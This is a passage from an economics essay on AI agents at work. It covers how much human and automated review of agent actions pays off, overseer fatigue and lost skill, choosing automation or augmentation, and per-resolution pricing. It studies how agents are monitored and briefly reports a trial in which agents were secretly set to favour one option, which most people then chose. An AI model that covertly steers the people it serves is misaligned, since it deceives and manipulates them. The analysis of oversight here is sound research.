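$$L > \frac{c}{e \times s}$$

Suppose a programmer who costs her employer $60 an hour spends 15 seconds on each review, so a review costs $0.25. Suppose also that one action in 10,000 is harmful. These numbers are illustrative, but the catch rates below come from Anthropic's study.

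| Who reviews | Share of harmful actions caught | Loss above which the review pays |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | $50,000 |
| Testers early in a session | about 17% | $14,700 |
| All testers | 13.6% | $18,400 |
| A person as reliable as the automated check | 89% | $2,800 |

Paying someone to approve every command wastes money at any of these catch rates if a harmful command can at worst ruin an afternoon's work, but even a bored reviewer is worth 25 cents if the command could erase a company's customer records. A sensible firm would therefore have people review only the few actions that could do great damage. Similarly, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

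The automated check uses a small amount of extra computing for each action. If that cost a cent, the check would pay for itself whenever the average harmful action cost more than about $112. Adding a human reviewer in the study would have raised the combined catch rate from 89% to 89.6%, because the reviewer would have caught only six commands that the software missed. At $0.25 a review, that is worth paying for only if the average harmful action costs more than about $440,000. This is the strongest case for removing people from routine approvals, but it depends entirely on a catch rate measured in testers with nothing at stake. If an attentive owner caught half of what the software missed, the threshold would fall to about $45,000.

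All of these thresholds rise and fall with the chance of harm, which is the hardest input to estimate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, each threshold falls to a tenth of its value. Review becomes harder to justify as an agent improves, even if the reviewer stays just as alert. Giving the agent new powers, such as access to a bank account, can reverse that at once by raising the loss from a harmful action.

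### Watching instead of approving

People can supervise an agent without approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in Anthropic's February study of Claude Code, new users let Claude run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

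One reading is that users get used to an agent that is nearly always right, tire of the prompts and switch them off. The August experiment supports this, since its testers grew less careful within a single session.

Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they stop approving actions in advance and instead watch the agent work, stepping in when something looks wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this interpretation, because people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less.

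Part of the rise may come simply from switching off the prompts, though. A user who gets a prompt for every action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once she has switched the prompts off, she has to interrupt instead, so interruptions would rise even if she were no more watchful. The 9% interruption rate also differs from a catch rate, because it includes users who changed their minds or thought of a better approach and leaves out harmful actions that went ahead while nobody was watching.

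Anthropic also notes that some of the change may be users adjusting Claude Code's default settings to their taste as they got to know it. Users who found Claude unreliable had probably stopped using it before they became experienced. A test like the August one, run on programmers who watch an agent in their own projects, would separate the two interpretations better than any of these usage figures.

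Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, so they can reasonably watch an agent instead of approving its actions. Watching works poorly for a shop that pays refunds immediately.

### What people can afford to check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a theory of the whole economy based on the shortage of human attention. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result hardly falls, because people have a fixed number of hours and often have to wait to see how things turn out. The range of tasks agents can do therefore grows faster than the range people can afford to check, and the economists call the difference the "measurability gap".

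When a customer asks for a $60 refund on a kettle and says it arrived cracked, a clerk can confirm for about a dollar that the customer bought it and that the returns policy covers it. She can't tell from her desk whether it really arrived cracked. To find out, the shop would have to pay for return shipping and for somebody to open the box, which could easily cost a good part of the $60, so it has to take the customer's word.

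In this theory, tasks that are cheap to automate fall in a "safe industrial zone" if they are also affordable to verify, and in a "runaway risk zone" if they are not. Work that machines can't yet do cheaply stays with people. The cost of verification helps explain why the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, since a user could judge the results in seconds. Longer jobs take longer to verify, so the runaway risk zone grows as agents take on more of them.

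Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use agents in that zone anyway, because other people bear part of the damage. The break-even rule can express this by adding the share *b* of the loss that the firm itself bears:

$$e \times s \times b \times L > c$$

At the testers' catch rate and the same illustrative prices, a firm that bears the whole loss should pay for a review when the loss exceeds $18,400, but a firm that bears only a tenth of it will pay only when the loss exceeds $184,000. Between those amounts, a review would save more than it costs, but the firm drops it because most of the savings would go to others. If competitors drop their reviews and cut their prices, a firm that keeps its own loses money. The economists warn that if many firms decide this way, measured output would be high while less and less of it did what anybody wanted.

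The theory is weakest where software can do the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, a model that cost very little to run caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, which is hard to reconcile with a cost of verification that depends on human hours. Catalini and colleagues anticipate this objection. They call using AI to verify AI a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the systems share blind spots and their errors spread together.

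The March test gives them some support. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Software seems to be catching up with human supervisors at spotting harm that is visible in the action itself, such as deleting a database. It is much harder to check what a person meant by a vague instruction, and often only that person knows.

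### Skills that supervision wears away

The cost of checking would rise further if people became worse at it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the job itself makes them worse: "Oversight degrades the overseer." Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

A person who uses an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging each of its steps from long, technical records that appear quickly. She gets tired and starts to rely on impressions, such as how fluent an explanation sounds. As the agent does more, she loses track of the details and eventually loses practice at the work itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment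 when she has to take over. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers train AI systems on human approval. Training will produce plans that are easy to skim if those are what tired people approve.

The argument combines fatigue and loss of skill, which have different remedies. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% within a session is strong evidence of fatigue, which a break might fix. Losing a skill takes months, and the evidence that agents cause it is thinner. It consists largely of users' own accounts, interviews (such as those at Microsoft that Passi also worked on), studies of older kinds of automation, and an early experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that some worried about losing skills.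 Engineers are well placed to notice such a loss, but nobody tested whether they could still do what they used to do.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that agents change faster than people can adjust, and that users have to authorise an agent's actions as they happen, whereas a search engine returns a page for them to judge. The February data supports the objection slightly more than they acknowledge, since experienced users at least intervened more often than beginners.

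Even a rested expert tends to accept what an AI agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which people's AI agents had secretly been assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The figure would be more informative if we knew how often people would have chosen that option unaided, but it suggests that a person who approves an agent's recommendation hasn't necessarily made her own decision.

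Catalini and colleagues add a slower danger, the "missing junior loop". People become good at checking work by doing it for years, but agents first take over the routine tasks that beginners learn from. Meanwhile, experienced staff record their judgement in the data that trains their replacements. Anthropic's hiring is consistent with agents taking over beginners' work. Junior employees fell from 27% of its new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in mid-2026, according to TechRadar. iXBT notes that the company was also growing fast and restructuring, so agents may not be the only reason.

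A company can hire few beginners without harm as long as others keep training them. But trained people can change jobs, so a firm that pays a beginner through three years of mistakes may lose her to a competitor in the fourth. Every firm would like experienced supervisors in 2035, and each is better off if another firm trains them. Agents make this old problem worse by doing the routine work that gave firms an immediate reason to employ beginners.

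Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both effects. Employers could plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers notice, rotate people between tasks, enforce breaks, and have reviewers regularly do the work without AI. Developers could present a finished batch of related actions for one careful review instead of asking about each. Some of these measures would pay for themselves. If breaks kept reviewers' catch rate at its early-session 17% instead of letting it drop to 5%, the loss at which a $0.25 review breaks even would fall from $50,000 to $14,700, before counting the cost of the breaks. But early evidence suggests that users prefer systems without this friction, so a vendor that adds it may lose users to one that doesn't.

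## When do firms replace people with agents, and when do they keep both?

A firm that brings in AI has to decide how closely to supervise it and whether it should replace a person or help them. Economists call the first use automation and the second augmentation. The same language model can serve either purpose, and the firm can start choosing between them by comparing costs.

Suppose a shop's customer service clerk costs $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on the average case, so each case costs $5. An assistant that drafts her replies costs 10 cents a case and makes her 15% faster. An agent costs 50 cents a case, resolves 70% of cases alone and passes the rest to her. The prices are illustrative, but the 15% and 70% figures are consistent with those Sierra's Clay Bavor gave for assistants and full agents.

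In an independent study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The number of issues each worker resolved per hour rose by 15% on average. The claim that agents can resolve about 70% of inquiries on their own comes from vendors. Sierra's founders told Axios that its system for Weight Watchers resolved nearly 70% of inquiries and earned 4.6 stars out of five from customers. Salesforce claims that the agent on its own help site solves about two thirds of customers' problems, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce productizes its own customer service AI agent for users*.

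An agent that settles 70% of cases removes less than 70% of a clerk's work, because it settles the easy ones. Suppose her cases take 10 minutes on average, but the 30% that the agent passes to her take 20 minutes each. Those cases already filled 60% of her time, so the agent saves only 40%.

| Arrangement | Staff cost per case | Software cost per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | $5.00 | none | $5.00 |
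| Clerk with an assistant | $4.35 | $0.10 | $4.45 |
| Agent, with a clerk for hard cases | $3.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 |
| Agent, with a clerk and an assistant for hard cases | $2.61 | $0.53 | $3.14 |

Replacing the clerk on easy cases saves more than making her faster on all of them, but the cheapest arrangement does both.

The comparison can easily go the other way. Let *W* be the staff cost of an average case, *g* the speed gain from the assistant and *m* its cost. Let *a* be the agent's cost per case, *r* the share it settles alone and *H* the staff cost of a case it passes on. Finally, let *e* be the share of its settled cases that it gets wrong and a clerk would have got right, and *L* the part of the resulting loss that the firm bears. The agent beats the assistant when

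$$a + (1-r)H + r\,e\,L < \frac{W}{1+g} + m$$

Before counting errors, the agent in the example saves 95 cents a case. If each mistake costs the shop a $60 refund, those savings disappear once the agent wrongly settles about one case in 44. Wages also matter. If the shop uses a contractor whose clerks cost $6 an hour, a clerk with an assistant costs 97 cents a case and the agent with a clerk costs $1.10. The two options cost the same at about $9 an hour.

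### Whether the work comes apart

All this assumes that the clerk can pick up a hard case where the agent left it. If she needs two extra minutes to find out what the agent has already told the customer, each case she receives costs another dollar. In many jobs the steps are more closely linked, and the person who does one step learns something she needs for the next. Combining steps can also change what a firm needs from its staff differently than automating them does, so Combemale, Whitefoot and colleagues (2021) collected shop-floor data on both kinds of change from four semiconductor firms for *Not all Technological Change is Equal*.

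Few jobs consist entirely of work that software can do. Before today's agents existed, Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock examined 950 occupations and found many in which machine learning could do some of the tasks but none in which it could do them all. Agents have since taken on many tasks that machine learning could not do then, so the finding that no occupation could be fully automated is out of date. Firms still automate individual tasks, though, and a person loses her job only when the remaining tasks no longer fill a job.

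Small productivity gains are hard for a firm to turn into savings. If an AI assistant makes each of a shop's three clerks 15% faster, the same work takes 2.6 clerks. Unless the shop has more work for them or cuts somebody's hours, it pays the same wages and the clerks have less to do. An agent that removes 40% of the work leaves enough for 1.8 clerks, so the shop can manage with two. A manager who needs to show a saving this year will prefer the agent, even if the assistant does more for the quality of the service.

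Whether a firm keeps or replaces its workers also affects who gains. Workers who are more productive with an assistant can ask for more money, since the firm still needs them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes a set of scenarios by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and other economists in which every fully automated task moves its whole wage bill from labour to the owners of capital. In the middle scenario, where software does three quarters of AI-performed work without a person, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 56.1% by 2030. The economists do not present these scenarios as forecasts. Under strong competition, the owners may not keep the gain for long, because rivals with the same agent cut their prices and the gain passes to customers.

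### Weak links

The service desk's cases are separate, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. In other work, every step has to go right. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled such work as a series of steps whose qualities multiply together, and named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. David Autor applied the model to automation in 2015, arguing that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable. The review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) reproduces the passage.

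Suppose a lender earns $100 on a loan if somebody gathers the right documents, judges the risk correctly and writes the contract without error, and earns nothing if any step fails. A loan officer gets each step right 90% of the time. The expected profit is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $100, or $72.90, and training her to judge risk correctly 95% of the time would add $4.05. Now suppose software gathers the documents and writes the contract, doing each correctly 99% of the time. Expected profit rises to $88.21, and the same training now adds $4.90, because fewer of her good judgements are lost to errors in the other steps. Poor automation makes good staff less valuable. If the software got each step right only 80% of the time, the training would add $3.20.

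Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that the officer now has spare time and will spend it on the remaining step. If the extra attention raises her judgement to 97%, expected profit reaches $95.07. So labour income can rise when a firm automates part of a job, and forecasts that add up a job's exposed tasks one by one will overstate how many people AI displaces.

That doesn't mean she keeps her job. Suppose she costs the lender $10 a loan, and ignore the cost of the software. If the agent's judgement is right 85% of the time, she adds $11.76 a loan and the lender keeps her. If it is right 88% of the time, she adds $8.82 and the lender lets her go. A three-point improvement in the agent takes the lender from having a person decide every loan to having nobody do so. In their model, Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that adoption can come in jumps, with several tasks automated together,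 even when the machines improve smoothly. A period in which AI makes workers more valuable may therefore be followed, with little warning, by one in which it replaces them.

The multiplication assumes that one failed step ruins everything, which is not always true. A lender can send back a faulty contract, for example, and where errors are that easy to find and fix, human judgement is worth less than the multiplication implies. Still, some evidence supports the general pattern. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) found in *The Remainder Effect* that firms ask for more detailed skills in their job advertisements after they automate. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that hiring managers there have come to value autonomy and judgement more, relative to technical expertise.

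### Do firms automate too much?

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson argues that developers have focused too much on machines that imitate people. He argues that these machines take away workers' bargaining power, so wealth and power become concentrated and people without power are trapped, with no way to improve their position. Labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget, so managers look there first for savings. But a machine that copies what people already do can only make existing things cheaper, and most of the value that economies have created came from new things. Sixty per cent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. An ancient economy that automated all its work would have had unlimited clay pots, but none of the products invented since.

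The argument is convincing for whole economies over decades, but weaker as advice to one firm. A shop that invents a new service takes a risk, and its rivals will copy the service if it succeeds. Cutting a clerk's hours brings a smaller gain, but the saving is nearly certain and starts in the first month. Each firm can reasonably choose the saving, even if firms as a group would be better off with more invention.

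In the worst case, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation, a machine is just good enough to replace a worker and barely cheaper. If the agent at the service desk cost $1.40 a case instead of 50 cents, the total would be $4.40, against $4.45 for a clerk with an assistant. The shop would switch to save five cents a case, and its clerks would lose $1.35 of paid work on each one. Very productive automation at least makes goods cheaper and so creates demand for labour elsewhere, but a saving of five cents creates almost none.

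Acemoglu applied this thinking to AI in a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He expects that within ten years AI will be able to fully take over less than 5% of work. He blames the industry's focus on automation on large technology companies' habit of selling software and advertising, concentrated markets that keep newcomers out, an ideological attachment to superhuman machines, and technology leaders' low opinion of human skill.

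Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, argued in an October 2026 essay that the bias towards automation comes partly from the intellectual culture of computer science. They accept that automation is sometimes right and that economic incentives favour it. But researchers build what they can score, and they usually score an AI system on its final output. The steps in between are hidden, so a person can hand over a task or take it back but can't easily work on it together with the system.

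Programming is the exception, which Unger and Narayanan explain by the data available for training. Programmers happen to publish the whole history of how they wrote their programs along with the finished code, and AI systems learned from that history. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without it, where coding agents learned to produce finished software directly, in a form no programmer could read, and programmers could only accept or reject the result. Lawyers and doctors are closer to that position today because they have no comparable public record of their working steps.

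They therefore want agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, and that respond fast enough for a person to stay absorbed in the work. They also want a person to be able to steer the agent continuously, and observe that in many systems with a human in the loop, she only gives an instruction at the start and then waits for the result.

Culture is difficult to separate from profit as an explanation. If collaborative agents are as promising as Unger and Narayanan believe, somebody should be able to make money by selling them, and they say a small but growing number of businesses are turning to them after being disappointed by automation. A lack of data better explains why the market might be slow. Recording how lawyers work is expensive, and no single law firm would gain enough from it to pay. But the same data could also be used to train agents that replace people.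 Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting records of people's working steps for that purpose, so better data alone wouldn't turn the industry towards collaboration.

### What happened in trials

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two combined. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks. Content creation showed gains, though far fewer experiments tested it.

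Most of those experiments used narrow prediction software that predates ChatGPT, but later work on more capable systems points the same way for decisions. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases either with GPT-4 or with their usual reference works. The median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors who had only the reference works. Because the cases were already written up, GPT-4 did not have to examine patients or decide what to ask them.

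The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes a study by MIT researchers in which radiologists' diagnoses became less accurate when they used an AI tool, although the tool by itself outperformed two thirds of them. The article treats this as a case of automation overreach and argues for tools that collaborate with doctors. But the result is at least as good a reason to divide the work. If radiologists can't tell when to trust the tool, a hospital may do better to give some scans to the software and the rest to radiologists than to have both look at every scan.

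These trials mostly tested one arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. The human in the loop of the kettle refund has the same role, so the results are another reason to doubt that her approval adds much. We can learn little from them about firms that divide the work, as the service desk does when its agent settles easy cases and passes on hard ones. Dividing the work this way depends on the agent recognising hard cases, because if it settles one it should have passed on, no one is there to notice the mistake.

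### What firms and their staff are doing

Anthropic's Economic Index has tracked the split between automation and augmentation since early 2025. A model classifies a sample of conversations with Claude by how the user works with it. Automation covers requests that the user hands over with little further input, such as "translate this document". Augmentation covers conversations in which the user learns something, works through drafts or asks for feedback. Because the labels describe how people use Claude, a conversation can count as automation without anyone losing a job, as when a lawyer has Claude translate a letter.

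The share of augmentation in Claude chats has hardly changed. It was 57% in January 2025 and 52% that November, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), and 53% in February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude automate more. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of their uses as automation, compared with about half in chat, and it found that automation still dominated in November. The automation share fell sharply in February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified, so it is weak evidence that firms were automating less.

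The gap between chat and business software exists partly because software connections lend themselves to automation. A program that sends Claude 10,000 invoices overnight is unlikely to go back and forth over each one, although Anthropic classed nearly a quarter of business uses as something other than automation. The June edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) has a more useful comparison because it covers people making the same things in different products. On a scale from 1 to 5, the amount of decision-making people left to Claude was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating the same tasks more. The median blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat and Cowork and a single instruction in Claude Code.

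The difference shrank only to 0.26 points when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, Sonnet. This supports the view that design affects how much people delegate, but doesn't prove it, because someone who wants to hand over a task will pick the product that makes it easy. The June data also fits Brynjolfsson's view, since both users and Claude contributed more to higher-paid work. In conversations about that work, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in those about the lowest-paid work, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

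The evidence on profits is less encouraging. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Steps that agents can't speed up could explain this. At Anthropic, between December 2025 and May 2026, contracts processed per legal employee rose 3.1 times, but deals closed per salesperson rose only 1.7 times and hires per recruiter 1.4 times, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Deals and hires depend on such steps, because a buyer has to agree and a candidate has to accept. Competition could also keep profits flat even where agents work well, if firms pass the savings on to customers.

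Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, thinks that organisations themselves are the obstacle to company-wide gains from AI. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, published in One Useful Thing, he reports that executives in several industries have told him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the company as a whole sees no boom, only arguments about who does what. These are executives' impressions, and a team can look very productive because it skips legal review.

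Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Their report, *Working with AI* (2026), found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles around the software. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, only two companies had eliminated a role and let someone go, while nine had cut outsourced work such as software development and customer support. Ten had hired more people because of AI, but about two thirds said they were hiring fewer than they otherwise would have.

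The size of the hiring effect is uncertain, since TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* puts the share of firms that reduced hiring at about 11%. The sample also leaves out companies that tried Claude and gave it up. But it makes sense that firms cut contractors and vacancies first, because those are the cheapest jobs to remove. Counts of layoffs will therefore understate replacement.

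Staff can also block replacement, because a firm needs its experts to explain the work before an agent can do it. One company in the interviews tried to double its expert reviewers' output with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards for complying. TechRadar quotes Anthropic's conclusion that such resistance can lead to "abandoned or fragile automations".

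### Klarna and PenFed

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known attempt at replacement. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. The assistant was an agent, since it could handle refunds and returns itself. Klarna said it did the work of 700 full-time staff, cut average resolution time from 11 minutes to under two, and would add $40 million to that year's profit. At that monthly volume, the added profit would be about $1.45 a conversation.

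In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that service quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. This was only a partial reversal, since the software went on handling most chats. By late that year Klarna said it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. The company had found that the remaining cases were worth paying people to handle. It took more than a year to say so, as one would expect when savings show up in the accounts immediately but annoyed customers leave gradually.

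PenFed, an American credit union, has moved much more slowly. It uses Salesforce's agents to find customer data faster than staff could and to streamline paperwork for loan applicants and officers. Nicole LaCamp, a senior vice president there, told TechTarget that employees were still the main testers and users of the agents, which mostly gathered information and took little action on their own. This is the loan example with the first step automated. Wrong figures go to an employee, who may notice them before they reach a member's account. Because a credit union's customers are also its owners, it has less to gain than most firms from saving money on error checks and letting customers bear the mistakes.

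PenFed's caution may not last. TechTarget describes Salesforce's service customers as still exploring, and Salesforce now sells agents with ready-made actions to shorten the process. LaCamp's long-term aim is an app that would analyse a member's finances and recommend next steps, but the member would still have to carry them out.

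## How do pricing models reward vendors for autonomy?

Software companies have their own reasons to want customers to go further than PenFed has. Most vendors of business software charge a monthly fee per seat, meaning for each employee who uses the product. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, credits Salesforce with helping to establish the practice 25 years ago. Seat pricing suits a vendor of AI assistants, because a clerk who works faster still needs a seat. But a vendor loses revenue if its agents do the work well enough for the customer to employ fewer people.

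Suppose a company has 1,000 support staff who each resolve 500 cases a month, and it pays $100 a month per seat, so the vendor earns $100,000 a month. The company then brings in agents that resolve 400,000 of its 500,000 monthly cases, and keeps 200 staff. The vendor's seat revenue falls to $20,000, even though its software is doing far more work. If the vendor instead charges $0.99 for each case the agents resolve, it earns $396,000, and the first 81,000 cases make up the lost $80,000.

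The volumes and the seat price are illustrative, and a real company would probably keep more than 200 people, since agents settle the easy cases first. The vendor would also have to pay for the AI models out of the $396,000. But $0.99 is a real price, and Tom Eggemeier, CEO of the customer-service software company Zendesk, says agents resolve 80 to 90% of cases at its most advanced customers (Tutova, 2026, *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*).

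Established vendors can't protect their seat revenue by holding agents back, because start-ups that sell only agents have no seat revenue to lose. Zendesk began charging per resolution in August 2024. Eggemeier told Tutova that the company didn't know how the change would affect it in the short or medium term, and that it could take the risk because it was privately owned. Exame mentions Splunk as a discouraging precedent, because its revenue fell for a time when it moved from one-off licences to subscriptions. Salesforce, which is publicly traded, agreed in 2026 to buy Fin, one of the best-known agents sold by result, for $3.6 billion.

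### What counts as a resolution

Under outcome-based pricing, vendors charge for each result an agent delivers. In customer service, that result is usually a resolution, a case the agent closes without a person's help. Few customers confirm that an answer solved their problem, so vendors have to decide whether to count a case as resolved when the customer doesn't reply.

The software company Intercom launched Fin in 2023 at 99 cents a resolution. According to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom originally charged only when the customer confirmed that the answer had worked. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains that Intercom now also charges when a customer reads an answer and leaves without asking for more help, even if she leaves in frustration. When Fin runs on another company's help desk, 24 hours of silence is enough for a charge.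 Intercom deducts the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, but a customer who has given up probably won't. Fin's marketing page *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* still claims that only confirmed solutions count.

On its standard plans, Zendesk waits until a conversation has been quiet for 72 hours, then has a separate AI model judge whether the agent solved the problem. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that since May the company has divided the cases its agents finish into "verified" resolutions, where further signals confirm a satisfactory result, and "contained" ones, where the agent handled the request and nobody followed up. Clients pay only for verified resolutions, at $1.50 each if they commit to a volume in advance and $2 otherwise.

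HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, switched in April 2026 from charging $1 for each conversation its agent handled to charging $0.50 for each one it resolved, according to The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*. If the agent resolves 60% of conversations, HubSpot's revenue per conversation falls from $1 to $0.30. HubSpot also treats up to 72 hours of silence as a sign of success.

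According to TechTarget, Salesforce's pay-per-resolution plan charges nothing if the customer abandons the conversation, gives negative feedback or goes to a person. This looks stricter than Fin's terms, but that depends largely on whether Salesforce counts a customer who reads an unhelpful answer and leaves as having abandoned the conversation.

Sierra agrees with its clients on the outcomes it will be paid for. *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?*, by its competitor My AskAI, lists a resolved conversation, an extra sale and a "saved cancellation" as examples. In a saved cancellation, the vendor earns its fee because a customer who came to cancel changed her mind, which may or may not be good for her.

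A shop can't compare these prices without knowing how its conversations end. Suppose it has 1,000 conversations a month, and its clerks solve every case they receive. In 300, the customer confirms that the agent solved the problem. In another 300, the customer stops replying, and an AI check finds the problem solved in 250 of them but can't confirm it in the other 50. In 100, the agent collects the details and hands the case to a clerk, as the shop designed it to do. In the last 300, a clerk takes over because the customer asks for a person or the agent fails.

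| Plan | Price per outcome | Conversations charged | Monthly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HubSpot | $0.50 | 600 | $300 |
| Fin | $0.99 | 700 | $693 |
| Zendesk, standard plan, committed volume | $1.50 | 550 | $825 |
| Zendesk Unlimited | $0.99 | 950 | $941 |

These charges leave out subscriptions. Zendesk Unlimited, announced in November 2026, has no seat fees, so it could be the cheapest of the four for a shop with many clerks. Zendesk and Fin also charge for different conversations at different prices, and a shop whose customers rarely confirm anything would get different totals. Zendesk complains that the definition of a resolution "varies wildly" between vendors.

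The same conversations can also produce different success rates. Zendesk's old formula counted only verified resolutions, which would put the shop's automated resolution rate at 55%. Since May the formula has also counted contained ones, which would raise the rate to 60% even though the agent solved no more problems. Zendesk warned clients that the figure might rise, and it doesn't charge for the added resolutions. But a manager might still present the rise to her board as progress.

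### Who pays when a person takes over

Under the simplest outcome-based pricing, the vendor earns nothing when a case goes to a person. Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive, told TechTarget that the client then pays for the human's time "and we don't get paid". This gives the vendor a reason to make its agent finish more cases alone. At the 1,000-person company, each extra percentage point of cases that agents resolve is worth $4,950 a month.

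Two vendors have since changed this rule. According to Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes*, the company has charged $0.99 since 12 March 2026 when Fin follows a procedure that the client designed to end with a handoff to a person. It still charges nothing if Fin gets stuck or the customer asks for a person. A bank that wants human oversight of disputed payments might have Fin gather the facts and leave the decision to an employee. Intercom would have earned nothing for this under the old terms, but it now earns as much as if Fin had decided the dispute itself.

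Zendesk Unlimited goes further and charges clients from $0.99 for each issue resolved in conversation, "whether by AI, a human, or both", and from $0.15 for each back-office task. Zendesk therefore earns the same fee if a clerk does the work, and probably makes more profit, because a clerk uses less computing than AI. The incentive to automate moves to the client, who pays the clerk's wage on top of the fee. The plan is in early access and Zendesk still sells seats, so it is too early to tell whether clients will automate less under it.

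Handover rules can also give the wrong incentive in sales. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin classifies a prospective buyer as meeting the client's criteria and $0.99 when it classifies her as not meeting them. The client writes the criteria, but the vendor's software applies them, and the vendor earns ten times as much when a buyer qualifies. HubSpot charges $1 for each sales lead that its agent recommends, whether or not the lead buys anything.

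### When a wrong answer still earns a fee

Outcome-based pricing also shifts some of the cost of failure to the vendor. Williams reports that Eggemeier, by his own account, tried to change a booking through an airline's chatbot, which failed to finish the change. The airline paid the chatbot's vendor $2 for the conversation and also paid for the software seat of the employee who sorted it out. Eggemeier was promoting Zendesk's alternative, but his complaint about charging per conversation is fair, because a vendor paid that way earns as much from a failure as from a success.

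A vendor that charges per resolution earns more from a better agent. Suppose it charges $0.99 for each case its agent resolves and spends $0.20 on computing for every case, resolved or not. On 1,000 cases, an agent that resolves 40% earns the vendor $196 after computing costs, while one that resolves 70% earns $493. The vendor loses money if the agent resolves 20% or fewer.

The reward for reliability depends on someone noticing the failures. Let *f* be the vendor's fee, *d* its computing cost, *p* the chance that the agent's answer is right, and *u* the share of wrong answers that pass as resolutions. The vendor gains by letting the agent answer, instead of handing the case over at once, when

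$$f\,\bigl(p + u(1-p)\bigr) > d$$

The shop has different interests. Let *H* be what it pays a clerk to handle the case, and *L* its loss from a wrong answer that nobody catches. If the answer is right, the shop saves *H* − *f*. If it is wrong and someone notices, the clerk handles the case as she would have anyway. The shop gains from letting the agent answer when

$$p\,(H - f) > u(1-p)\,(L + f - H)$$

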